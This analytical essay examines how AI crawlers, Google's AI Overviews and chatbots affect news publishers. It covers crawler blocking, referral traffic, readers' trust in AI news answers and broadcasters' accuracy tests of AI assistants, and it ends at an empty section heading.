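Most large publishers try to keep AI crawlers out. *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a study by the marketing software company BuzzStream, examined the robots.txt files of the 50 most visited news sites in each of Britain and the United States. According to Search Engine Journal, 79 percent of the sites blocked at least one training crawler, and 71 percent blocked at least one crawler that fetches pages to answer questions.

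Smaller publishers block AI crawlers less often, either because they are less concerned or because they haven't yet acted. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, checks about 500 publishers for its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Of these, 38 percent block GPTBot and 41 percent block Common Crawl's crawler. About half block none of the 63 crawlers on the IPTC's list, while about a quarter block more than 20.

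Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at The Telegraph, told BuzzStream that publishers block AI crawlers because there is "almost no value exchange", Press Gazette reported. But some large publishers, including Fox News, The Independent and Politico, allowed all 11 AI crawlers in that analysis.

Blocking does little for a news agency because a crawler can copy a dispatch from any client's site that allows it. If five clients publish a dispatch, and each has a 38 percent chance of blocking GPTBot, the chance that all five block it is 0.38⁵, or less than 1 percent. This calculation assumes that clients choose independently, which they don't, but Reuters has thousands of clients. The agency could require them by contract to block AI crawlers, but it would then have to check thousands of robots.txt files in many countries and persuade clients that they won't lose readers.

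Blocking AI crawlers might reduce news publishers' traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large newspaper sites, most of which began blocking AI crawlers at different times from mid-2023. They compared each site's visits before and after it blocked with visits to sites that hadn't blocked yet or never did. Within six weeks of blocking, sites had about 7 percent fewer weekly visits than the comparison suggested they would have had otherwise. Nineteen of the 24 sites that blocked had made no other relevant change to robots.txt, and earlier falls in traffic didn't predict which sites would block.

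A drop in visits could mean fewer bots, so Zhao and Berman repeated the test with a panel that records the browsing of American households. They got a similar figure, but the margin of error included no effect. Over a longer period, the estimates stopped being statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Publishers outside the top 100 showed no sign of a loss.

They suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocking publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. The timing is a little hard to reconcile with this explanation. Blocking a training crawler does not affect a model that has already been trained, and few people were getting news from chatbots in 2023. The data for the main result also end before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The 7 percent figure is a reason for a large newspaper to test blocking before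 committing to it, but a poor guide to the effect of blocking in 2026.

### When crawlers ignore the file

Tests of whether crawlers obey robots.txt have produced different results, partly because researchers measured different things. An earlier study cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions* found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all obeyed it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports fairly high compliance by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, which surprised the researchers. It also reports that bots of all kinds complied less as the rules grew stricter.

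TollBit's numbers are much worse for the AI companies. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) estimates that about 13 percent of AI bot requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that the share had reached 30 percent by the fourth quarter. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells publishers a way to charge bots, and its network may not resemble the rest of the web.

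It also counts any request for a forbidden page as a violation, regardless of the crawler operator's stated policy. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when ChatGPT-User fetches a page, because a person asked for it. Perplexity and Google take a similar view of their own user-triggered fetchers, while Anthropic says all three of its crawlers respect the file. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what robots.txt covers, rather than whether anyone broke a promise.

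The companies reasonably argue that a person may read a public page with or without software. But a newspaper that blocks ChatGPT-User has made clear that it doesn't want the chatbot fetching its pages, and a chatbot's summary may replace a visit to its site. In practice, a publisher can have some confidence that large AI companies will honor its refusal to let them train on future articles. It has much less control over live fetching, the use for which today's news is most valuable.

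A site can block crawlers by refusing their connections instead of relying on the file. Cloudflare announced in July that from 15 September it would do this by default on pages that carry advertising on new domains. The default blocks crawlers that gather training data or act for a user in real time, but admits those that index pages for search. It probably affects small sites most, since they are the least likely to have written their own rules.

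### Pages taken and visits sent back

Publishers tolerated search engines' crawlers for decades because the engines sent readers in return. To see whether AI companies do the same, Cloudflare divides the number of pages a company's crawlers request by the number of page visits its links bring. Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) puts OpenAI's ratio for news sites at 152 to 1 in the first week of August 2025, and Anthropic's at 2,500 to 1. The ratios across all sites were far higher, so the most dramatic figures in circulation overstate the imbalance for news publishers.

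More recent figures, also from Cloudflare's data, cover all sites. Two marketing and technology sites collected them, TechnologyChecker for the first quarter of 2026 and SEOmator, in its *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), for the autumn. The table gives the number of pages crawled for each visit sent back.

| Company | All sites, August 2025 | News sites, August 2025 | All sites, early 2026 | All sites, October 2026 |
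|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | nearly 50,000 | 2,500 | 20,583 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 887 | 152 | 1,255 | above 484 |
| Perplexity | 118 | 32.7 | 111 | 4,049 |

Anthropic's ratio fell by about 98 percent in little more than half a year, while Perplexity's rose more than thirtyfold. Readers' habits can't have changed that much. The ratio also changes when a company crawls more or less for training, or when its links stop passing on where a visitor came from. SEOmator reports that ChatGPT's links stopped passing on this information, so visits from ChatGPT now appear to have no source, and OpenAI's ratio looks worse than it is. Anthropic has also questioned Cloudflare's method, according to a blog post by 8Seneca.

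A deeper problem with dividing pages crawled by visits is that the ratio includes training crawls, which don't send readers to news sites. A company can therefore improve its ratio by crawling less for training, without sending any more readers. A more informative measure would compare only the pages fetched for answers with the visits those answers produce. Still, even the lowest ratio for news sites, Perplexity's in August 2025, is about 33 pages per visit, which seems too little traffic to sustain a publisher.

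### Google's harder bargain

A publisher that blocks OpenAI loses little that it can see, but blocking Google could lose it most of its search readers. Google explains to website owners that its AI features draw on the same index as ordinary search, and its crawler, Googlebot, fills that index. For about two years after AI Overviews began, a newspaper could not block Googlebot from using its articles in the AI summaries without also leaving the search results.

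Google offered publishers partial ways to opt out. Google-Extended, an entry in robots.txt, lets a site keep its content out of training for Google's Gemini models, but it doesn't affect AI Overviews. The nosnippet tag keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews, but it also removes the excerpt from the page's ordinary search result, as Search Engine Journal noted. A result without an excerpt probably gets fewer clicks than those with one. The regulator CMA concluded in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) that publishers had "insufficient choice" over how Google's AI used their content.

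This has partly changed. On the day of the CMA's decision, Google began testing a switch in Search Console, its free tool for site owners. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* explains that a site can use the switch to leave AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Google promises not to count this choice against the site in its other results. The test began with some British sites, and Herdl, a digital agency, has since reported that owners in the United States and elsewhere can also see the switch.

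A site that opts out still gives up all traffic from Google's AI features, which Google keeps expanding. In July, Google was placing its Top Stories carousel, a row of prominent news links, inside AI Overviews. A publisher that opts out may therefore lose its place there, according to Southern (2026) in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*.

Publishers also had to decide whether to opt out without knowing what they would lose. Digital Matters' *Google's Generative AI Performance Report Shows Impressions, Not Clicks* (2026) pointed out that in October, Google's report on its AI features showed how often a site had appeared in them but not how many people had clicked. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December to supply click figures to British publishers, and another three months to let them opt out page by page. Opting out also doesn't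 undo earlier training. Google told the regulator that it couldn't feasibly remove content from models it had already trained, PPC Land reported.

Competition between newspapers makes opting out even harder. If one newspaper opts out, Google can base the same answer on another newspaper's version of the same Reuters dispatch and link to that instead. A newspaper may therefore lose by opting out alone, even if it would prefer that all newspapers opt out together. Reuters can't opt out on the sites where most of its text appears, because only a site's owner can do so.

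Cloudflare is pressing Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI training. Under the rules Cloudflare announced for September, a crawler that does both gets the stricter of the customer's two settings. Googlebot is among the crawlers it said it would block for customers who refuse training, unless they opt out of the change. A newspaper that overlooks the setting could accidentally block its main source of readers.

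### What news is worth to a model

Galloni's only evidence that AI companies find journalism "disproportionately valuable" was OpenAI's remark about copyrighted material in general. OpenAI made it in written evidence to a House of Lords committee on large language models, and newspapers reported it in January 2024. OpenAI was defending its freedom to copy widely, and argued that nobody could train a leading model without copyrighted material because copyright covers nearly everything people write, including blog posts, forum posts, scraps of code and government documents.

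In the same month, OpenAI made a claim close to the opposite of what Galloni's argument needs. *OpenAI and journalism* describes news as a tiny slice of the training data and says that no single source, including The New York Times, matters much to what a model learns. OpenAI had just been sued, so it had good reason to play down the value of the Times. But the statement is plausible as far as it goes, because a model trains on trillions of tokens and even a large newspaper's archive makes up a very small part of them.

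A small share of the training data can still be worth more than its size suggests, which is what "disproportionately" means. The best way to test this is to train similar models with and without news. Javier de la Rosa and colleagues (2024) did this kind of experiment for Norwegian in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. Adding newspapers and books tended to improve performance across a range of tasks, while fiction seemed to reduce it. This supports Galloni, but the web has far less Norwegian than English, so each newspaper probably matters more in Norwegian. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of original reporting from that of everything else newspapers print.

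Much of the dispute comes from confusing the value of one publisher with the value of all of them. Suppose ten sites report the CMA's decision, and a chatbot needs only one of them to answer correctly. Removing any one site makes no difference, so each adds nothing to the other nine, but removing all ten makes a correct answer impossible. OpenAI and Galloni can therefore both be right when OpenAI says it doesn't need any particular newspaper and Galloni says it needs newspapers. This puts publishers at a disadvantage because they mostly negotiate one at a time.

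Reuters is in a better position than most publishers when it alone has a story, as it did with the mass grave in Syria. A chatbot relying on older text could not have answered a question about the grave on the morning the story appeared. But the advantage lasts only until Reuters' clients publish the story, because an AI company can then get it from any client site that is open. Reuters can still offer the report some minutes earlier, with corrections and a clear right to use it. That is worth a good deal to a company that wants to answer questions about breaking news, but not much to one that is training a model for next year.

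If enough publishers blocked AI crawlers, the price AI companies pay for news could rise. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60 percent of reputable news sites disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites. An AI company that obeyed every robots.txt file would therefore have a worse supply of free news than a human reader has, and more reason to pay for it. But for most big stories, it would need only one reputable site that allows its crawler, and many still do.

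## What AI answers do to publishers' readership and income

A newspaper may lose readers when an AI answer uses its reporting. Galloni said that the audiences newsrooms have built are moving to technology companies. Of the problems she warned about, this one probably costs Reuters' newspaper clients the most, because much of their online income depends on people visiting their sites.

### What a visit is worth

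Referral traffic is publishers' term for visits that reach their site through a link on another service. For example, someone who hears that a local hospital is closing might search for its name on Google and click on a link to the regional newspaper. Advertisers pay the paper a small sum for showing their ads on the page. The visitor may also sign up for a newsletter, come back directly next time and eventually buy a subscription.

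If someone searches for news of a closure and the AI summary above the links gives the closing date and the nearest alternative, they have little reason to open the article. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that at least half of the pages cited in these summaries carry display advertising, so a site's owner often loses income when a reader doesn't click.

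Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a newspaper site gets 6 million visits a month, 1.2 million of them through search, and earns $25 in advertising per thousand visits. If a third of the search visits disappear, the site loses 400,000 visits and $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year. That is a little under 7 percent of its advertising income, because most of its readers arrive by other routes.

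Lost subscriptions can cost more than lost advertising. If one search visit in 5,000 leads to a subscription, and the average subscriber pays $200 before cancelling, the 400,000 lost visits would have brought in 80 subscribers and $16,000. With the $10,000 in lost advertising, the total loss is $26,000 a month, or $312,000 a year, while the cost of producing the stories stays the same. If a reporter costs $100,000 a year, the paper can afford three fewer reporters.

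A site that gets 70 percent of its visits from search would lose 23 percent of its advertising income in the same way. Some specialist publishers report much larger losses. Xu and colleagues mention the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70 percent of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell 90 percent. These are extreme cases, and publishers who have just lost most of their income may misjudge the cause.

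### Who gets news from chatbots

The *Digital News Report 2026*, from which Galloni took her figures on chatbots, is a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets. Polling companies recruit the respondents from online panels, so the survey misses people who aren't online and probably overstates how common chatbots are in countries with many such people. It also relies on what people remember and are willing to admit.

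The share of survey respondents who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year, but it didn't grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the survey, attributes the rise largely to parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and to southern and eastern Europe. If American newspapers lost readers in the past year, growth in chatbot use for news is therefore unlikely to be the main reason.

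Only 1 percent of respondents called AI their main source of news. Chatbots are most popular with people who already follow the news closely. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18 percent get news from them, compared with 7 percent of people who get news just once a day. This suggests that most users are adding a chatbot to their other sources. Publishers still have some reason for concern, since heavy news consumers are presumably also the most likely to pay for a subscription.

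Whether a chatbot replaces a visit to a publisher's site also depends on what people ask. The most common use, reported by 42 percent of chatbot news users, is asking follow-up questions. The original article often doesn't answer these, so they may not replace a visit. About a third of users ask for the latest news or for a summary, and either could easily replace a visit. In Britain and Canada, summaries are the most common use.

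Galloni was right that these figures are missing a great deal because they exclude the AI summaries in search results. Google says more than 2 billion people see its AI Overviews, which, unlike chatbot answers, appear without being requested.

### Four percent or 42 percent

The survey also asked how often people click through to the original news source, and press reports got the answer wrong. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4 percent of active chatbot users regularly do so. PPC Land also attributed the 4 percent to chatbot users and compared it with 19 percent for search. If these figures were right, search users would be almost five times as likely to click through as chatbot users.

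The 4 percent is a share of all respondents in the 27 markets where the institute asked the question, including those who never use a chatbot for news. Only 9 percent of respondents use one for news, and 42 percent of those users said they always or often click through, which is just under 4 percent of all respondents.

| Where people get news | Users who always or often click through | Same people as a share of all respondents |
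|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 42% | 4% |
| Search engines | 44% | 19% |
| Social media | 36% | 17% |

Chatbot users report clicking about as often as search users, and more often than people who get news on social media. The 4 percent figure combines how many people use chatbots with how often those people click, so it helps publishers estimate how many readers chatbots might send, but it doesn't measure how chatbot users behave. In Britain the figure is 1 percent.

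The 42 percent figure is probably too high. The institute warns that people may misremember, or may claim to check sources because it sounds responsible. "Often" is also vague. Someone who opens a source once every five questions may consider that often, but the publishers behind the other four answers get nothing.

Among people who click through, chatbot users are less likely to say they want more detail (51 percent, compared with 59 percent of search users and 60 percent of social media users) and more likely to say they want to verify the news or find out about its source. Someone who only wants to confirm a date may spend less time on a newspaper's site, though the institute didn't measure that.

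### How far search traffic has fallen

The most widely quoted traffic figures come from Chartbeat, whose software measures publishers' audiences. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* cites Chartbeat data showing that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell 33 percent worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025. The fall in the United States was 38 percent.

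This one-year fall is very large partly because it is measured from an unusually high starting point. According to Library Learning Space (2026), Google search visits in the same data fell only 21 percent from May 2023 to November 2025. If May 2023 is 100, November 2025 is 79, and November 2024 must have been about 118. That was the month of the US presidential election, and some of the later fall was a return to normal.

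Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports the newest figures, Chartbeat data from March showing that search referrals fell over two years by 60 percent for small publishers (1,000 to 10,000 page views a day), 47 percent for medium-sized ones and 22 percent for large ones. Readers who know a newspaper's name can go straight to it, while a small site may depend on people who have never heard of it. Axios added that news sites are making up part of the loss through more direct visits and more clicks between pages on the same site. According to PPC Land's account of the same data, chatbots are sending far too few readers to replace the lost search traffic.

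Other measures show less damage. Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, surveyed its members over eight weeks in mid-2025, and the median member's Google search visits were down 10 percent from a year before. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reports that search, including Google's Discover feed, supplied 19 percent of publishers' traffic in July 2025, up from under 16 percent in January 2019. That makes it unlikely that search alone was collapsing, though search visits could still have fallen if publishers' total traffic shrank.

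Publishers expect the decline to continue. In a Reuters Institute survey, 280 media leaders in 51 countries forecast, on average, that search visits would fall another 43 percent over three years. That is about 17 percent a year, roughly half the rate of decline in the year before the survey.

### Searches with and without the summary

Traffic totals can't show how much of the fall AI caused, because Google made other changes and the news changed too. Comparing similar searches with and without an AI Overview is a better way to measure AI's effect.

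The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, studied the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025 (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). About 18 percent of their 68,879 searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-generated summary. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

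Google tends to show summaries for questions, and a question with a short answer might get few clicks anyway. Chapekis and colleagues controlled for each search's length and wording and each person's habits, and the difference in clicks remained. They don't claim that the summaries caused it. They also reconstructed the results pages in April, some weeks after the searches, so a few people may have seen different pages from the ones recorded.

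*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) reports an experiment that largely settles the question of cause. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install an extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one group, chosen at random. For another, it deleted any AI Overview before the person saw it and moved the links up to fill the space. More than 95 percent of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

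When Google produced a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people from whom the extension had hidden it. The summary removed about 38 percent of the clicks and raised the share of searches that ended without any click from 54 to 72 percent. On searches where Google produced no summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is consistent with the summary causing the difference. Only summaries at the top of the page, where Google places more than 80 percent of them, had this effect.

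A June revision raised the estimated loss of clicks slightly, to 39.8 percent, PPC Land reported. Agarwal and Sen later wrote in ProMarket that links inside the summaries produced only about 8 percent of all clicks. That is far too few to replace the visits lost to the summaries.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the American launch of AI Overviews to compare visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in other languages. The estimated fall in English traffic was about 15 percent, according to Xu and colleagues. Agarwal and Sen point out that something else could have reduced English traffic at the same time, but the result covers hundreds of thousands of articles in ordinary use, which a two-week experiment can't.

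The 38 percent drop in clicks applies only to searches with an AI summary, which made up 42 percent of searches in the experiment. Out of 100 searches, 42 had a summary and produced about 16 clicks, compared with about 26 without one. The other 58 were unaffected and produced about 37. Total clicks therefore fell from roughly 63 to 53, or by about 16 percent.

That is a serious loss from a single design change, but it is only about half of the fall that Chartbeat measured for news sites. If AI Overviews cut visits by about 40 percent on the searches where they appear, they could cause a 33 percent fall in a site's search visits on their own only if those searches used to supply more than 80 percent of the visits. No evidence suggests that they are that common for news. The experiment might understate the effect on phones, where a summary fills more of the screen, and two weeks is too short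 to see whether people gradually stop thinking of newspapers as a place to look. Even so, AI summaries probably explain a good part of the decline, but not all of it.

### Google's reply

Google denies that its products are to blame. Nick Fox, the senior vice-president who runs search, said on a podcast in 2025 that "from our point of view, the web is thriving". A few months later the company told an American court almost the opposite. Fortune (2025) reported that Google argued the open web was declining so badly that breaking up its advertising business would only speed up the decline and hurt publishers. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the filing was about website advertising, as it was, and Fox was thinking of the number of pages or searches, as he may have been. But a decline in website advertising would still hurt newspapers that depend on it.

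Google has also claimed that the remaining visits are better, because people who click after reading a summary are more interested. If a site loses a third of its search visits but each remaining one is worth 50 percent more, its income from search is unchanged. Agarwal and Sen measured how long people stayed on the sites they reached and how often they left at once, and found no difference between the two groups. They didn't measure purchases or subscriptions, so Google could still be right about those, but it would need to provide figures to show it.

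The AI summaries didn't lead people to search more in the experiment, so extra searches didn't make up for the clicks websites lost. People with the summaries also didn't report a better search experience than people without them, but the experiment hid the summaries for only two weeks, which may be too short for anyone to miss them.

Clicks on Google's own advertisements didn't measurably fall either, although Agarwal and Sen say they could have missed a small change. Xu and colleagues found that these advertisements still appear on pages with AI Overviews, sometimes above the summary. Google seems able to answer users' questions itself and still earn money from the advertisements on the page.

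### Whether it happens to news

Most of this evidence covers websites of every kind, and news sites may be affected differently. In May 2025 Google's vice-president for news partnerships said that "AI Overviews are purposefully not triggered for hard news queries", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories*. Hard news covers serious current events and makes up most of Reuters' reporting.

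The statement was roughly true when Google made it. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Appear In 3.9% Of Trending News Searches, Study Finds* describes a test of more than 10,000 trending news terms by the search analytics firm NewzDash, in which summaries were rare. More than a year later, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches and got a summary for 13.7 percent of them. The rate was 7.5 percent for politics but 26.2 percent for business and finance, which is more relevant to Reuters.

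An Australian study found far more AI summaries, which appeared for nearly half of the political and news searches examined by Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (ADM+S Centre, 2026). For all searches, Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives July estimates of 43 percent from Similarweb and 48 percent from Semrush, two web analytics firms.

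| Time | Searches | Share with an AI Overview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | Trending news | 3.9% | Search Engine Journal |
| March 2025 | All, by an American panel | 18% | Chapekis and colleagues |
| January–February 2026 | All, by American Chrome users | 42% | Agarwal and Sen |
| March–April 2026 | Trending in the US | 13.7% (politics 7.5%) | Xu and colleagues |
| May 2026 (published) | Politics and news | nearly half | ADM+S Centre |
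| July 2026 | All | 43% or 48% | Search Engine Roundtable |

Differences in how the searches were worded could explain much of the gap between 7.5 percent and nearly half. Xu and colleagues got summaries for 64.7 percent of searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of the rest. Trending searches are mostly short, often just a name. A year earlier, Pew had found summaries for 8 percent of searches of one or two words and 53 percent of those with ten or more, Fortune reported. The Reuters Institute compared British searches about the Iran war and found that Google showed a summary when the search was for background but not when it was for the latest news.

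AI answers threaten a newspaper's explainer on the causes of a war much more than its report of this morning's air strike. The explainer also keeps attracting search visits for months, so it may have earned more per hour of work than the report. An agency that mainly sells breaking news has somewhat less to worry about, at least for now.

Define Media Group, a search consultancy, has the most optimistic numbers for breaking news. MediaPost's *Search Clicks Show Major Decrease As Traffic For Top Stories Grows* reports that breaking-news traffic from Google to the publishers Define studied rose 103 percent between November 2024 and early 2026, while clicks from ordinary search results fell 42 percent after Google expanded AI Overviews in May 2025. But most of the growth came from Discover, Google's feed of suggested stories, according to MediaPost's *AI Winks At News*. Wars and other big events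 also drove people to the news in that period, and publishers can't count on more of them each year.

The protection also seems to be weakening. In some of Search Engine Roundtable's examples, AI Overviews for breaking stories pushed the Top Stories links further down the page. In late July, *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* (Tobitt, 2026) described the addition of these links to the summaries as a sign that Google was increasingly summarising breaking news. The added links may return some of the lost visits, most often for entertainment news, where they appear most.

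Scrunch, a company that sells brands help with AI search, thinks the damage to news is smaller than the experiment implies. Its *Surviving the clickpocalypse* draws on an opt-in panel from February to June 2026. Scrunch accepts that hiding a summary increases clicks, but argues that in news Google mostly shows summaries on searches that never produced many clicks. This isn't true of searches in general. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who couldn't see the summaries clicked an average of 0.61 times on searches that would have had a summary and 0.66 times on the others. It may still be true of news, where someone who asks for an election date or a match score wants one fact. Nobody has yet run the experiment on news searches alone.

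### Other reasons readers leave

Newspapers were losing readers before AI Overviews existed. Zhao and Berman split visits to the 30 large newspaper sites in their study by how people arrived, and found that direct visits fell before May 2024 while search visits held steady. ChatGPT was available for most of that time, but few people used it for news, so the decline more likely came from people moving to social video or tiring of the news.

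Both kinds of visit fell after May 2024. Google launched AI Overviews that month and changed its ranking system in August, so the totals can't separate the effects of the two changes. But AI Overviews don't directly explain the continued fall in direct visits, because someone who types in a newspaper's address never sees one.

These causes should affect visits differently. AI summaries should reduce search visits most, especially to pages that answer a simple question. Social video should reduce direct visits, and a loss of interest in news should reduce visits of every kind. Chartbeat's data show some of each pattern. Press Gazette noted that publishers of weather, television listings and horoscopes were more likely to report losses. That fits the AI explanation well. But between May 2023 and November 2025, visits from all outside sources fell 24 percent, slightly more than the 21 percent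 fall in visits from Google search. If AI summaries had been the main cause over the whole period, search visits should have fallen more than the rest.

Visits from Google Discover fell 21 percent in the year to November 2025 in Chartbeat's data, although they grew for Define's publishers. AI Overviews can't explain the fall, because people scrolling through a feed haven't asked a question. Google may have chosen to recommend other things. Visits from Facebook rose 9 percent in the same year, so a platform can change a newspaper's traffic in either direction without any AI answer.

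Galloni's claim that audiences are moving to technology companies is therefore well supported, but AI is one of several ways this happens. A publisher that won full payment for every AI answer would recover some of its losses, but it would still have lost the readers who now watch videos instead.

### How the loss reaches an agency

Reuters sells most of its news under contract, so a fall in its clients' traffic doesn't immediately reduce its income. The loss comes at renewal, if the client wants to pay less or cancel. If a tenth of the 2,000 clients sharing the cost of a $500,000 investigation leave, the price for each of the others rises from $250 to about $278, or Reuters has to do less of the work.

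Gradual financial pressure on mid-sized and large newspapers is a greater danger to Reuters than the losses at small sites. These newspapers still buy a full service and have lost between a fifth and a half of their search traffic in two years. Small sites have lost the largest share of their search visits, but they probably matter less to Reuters because they presumably pay the least for news, if they buy from an agency at all. Banks and other financial clients don't depend on Google for readers.

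A newspaper in that position could also decide to buy more from Reuters, because an editor who has just closed a foreign bureau needs the agency's reports more than before. But text that hundreds of sites carry is the easiest for an AI summary to replace, since Google can draw on any copy. A client may reasonably ask why it should pay for a dispatch that no longer brings readers to its site.

Early evidence of how publishers are responding to AI is mixed for Reuters. Zhao and Berman found no fall in newspapers' advertisements for editorial jobs relative to other roles after ChatGPT appeared, and no faster growth in text. The number of interactive elements on newspaper pages rose 68 percent relative to retail sites, and images accounted for most of the growth in new web addresses. If publishers are paying for what an AI summary can't easily reproduce, Reuters' photographs and video may hold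 their price better than its text.

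## Whether AI news answers are trusted and accurate

Galloni told her Sydney audience, "The further news travels from a human reporter, the less people believe it." If she is right, AI companies have a reason to buy reporting, because a chatbot is a poor product if nobody believes it. Before that line, in the text that radioinfo published, she said there is "abundant evidence" that AI-generated content isn't accurate enough for users. But the figures she then gave measure trust rather than accuracy. People can distrust a correct answer or believe a wrong one, so her claims about trust and accuracy need separate evidence.

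### Four figures and a slope

Galloni took her figures from the Reuters Institute, whose *Digital News Report 2026* had just come out. She said 37 percent of people trust the news overall, 32 percent trust news they reach through search, 22 percent trust news on social media, and 20 percent trust news in AI answers.

radioinfo's introduction to the speech labels these "American figures", a phrase Galloni didn't use. The 37 and 20 percent are averages across the survey's markets. In the United States only 25 percent of people trust the news, which is less than her figure for search alone.

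The survey measures overall trust by asking whether people agree that they can trust most news most of the time. It asks separately about news in search engines, on social media and from AI chatbots. These questions distinguish news by channel, not by how directly it comes from the person who reported it. A Reuters dispatch found through Google is word for word the same as the one on a newspaper's home page. Pictures that a photographer took herself on a bombed street count as social media if she posts them there, while a newspaper's rewrite of another newspaper's story counts as news, even though it is further from the original reporting.

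The 37 percent covers whatever people have in mind when they think of news, so it isn't a measure of trust in reporters either. The drop from 37 to 20 percent may well reflect distrust of technology companies, or of strangers on the internet. To test Galloni's claim, someone would have to show people the same story with different numbers of intermediaries between them and the reporter, and ask how much they believed it.

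The 20 percent also averages two very different groups. According to The Decoder, 44 percent of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get there, compared with 17 percent of people who don't. Users make up about a tenth of respondents, and

0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17 ≈ 20,

so the figure Galloni quoted is mostly the opinion of people who have no recent experience of the thing they are judging. If a fifth of people used chatbots for news and each group kept its present level of trust, the average would rise to about 22 percent, level with social media, without any improvement in the answers. That may be optimistic, because the people who trusted chatbots most were probably the first to use them.

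Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the survey, said in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that users seem to think AI does reasonably well at these tasks. Trust among users is 44 percent, compared with 37 percent for news overall. The comparison slightly favors chatbots, since their users follow the news more closely than most people and may trust all news more. Trust and use are also very strongly correlated across countries (R² = 0.81, where 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly), but the correlation can't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or using them builds trust.

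Trust is lowest in Britain, where only 6 percent trust news from chatbots. Yet BBC research from 2025 found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as do almost half of those under 35. The two surveys asked different questions in different years, but timing is unlikely to explain such a large gap. People may well dislike the idea of getting news from a chatbot but still believe the summary they read. If so, their general distrust doesn't make them much less likely to believe a wrong answer.

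An AI company will pay more for Reuters' reporting if the Reuters name makes its answers more believable. The best support for this is a survey described in Press Gazette's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), whose title gives the main conclusion. The finding fits Galloni's condition that AI companies must credit what they use.

However, publishers credited in AI answers, including news agencies that license their names to chatbots, risk losing trust when the AI makes mistakes. In the BBC's research, 42 percent of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Audiences blamed the news brand as well as the AI company, even when the AI alone made the mistake.

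### What journalists found in 2025

The most widely cited test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and any slant added by the assistant.

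The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and a problem of any size in 81 percent. The significant problems were not all factual errors. Sourcing was the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, including those that gave no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent, and significant problems with missing context affected 14 percent.

| Assistant, mid-2025 | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
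|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the total a good deal. Without it, the rate for the other three assistants together is about 34 percent.

The rate of problems also varied by question. When asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, the assistants gave answers with significant problems other than sourcing 9 percent of the time. When asked for the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing, they did so 47 percent of the time. This makes chatbots less reliable for breaking news, and it is roughly what one would expect if the assistants were picking up old reports.

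Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most people don't ask for news that way, and the instruction may have led assistants to claim sources they hadn't found. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. But they published the criteria, and anyone who clicks the link can see some of the mistakes.

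The answers had improved since a similar BBC test, published in February 2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the second. The share of questions the assistants refused also fell, from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, and a system that rarely refuses will sometimes answer when it shouldn't.

### Newer models and harder questions

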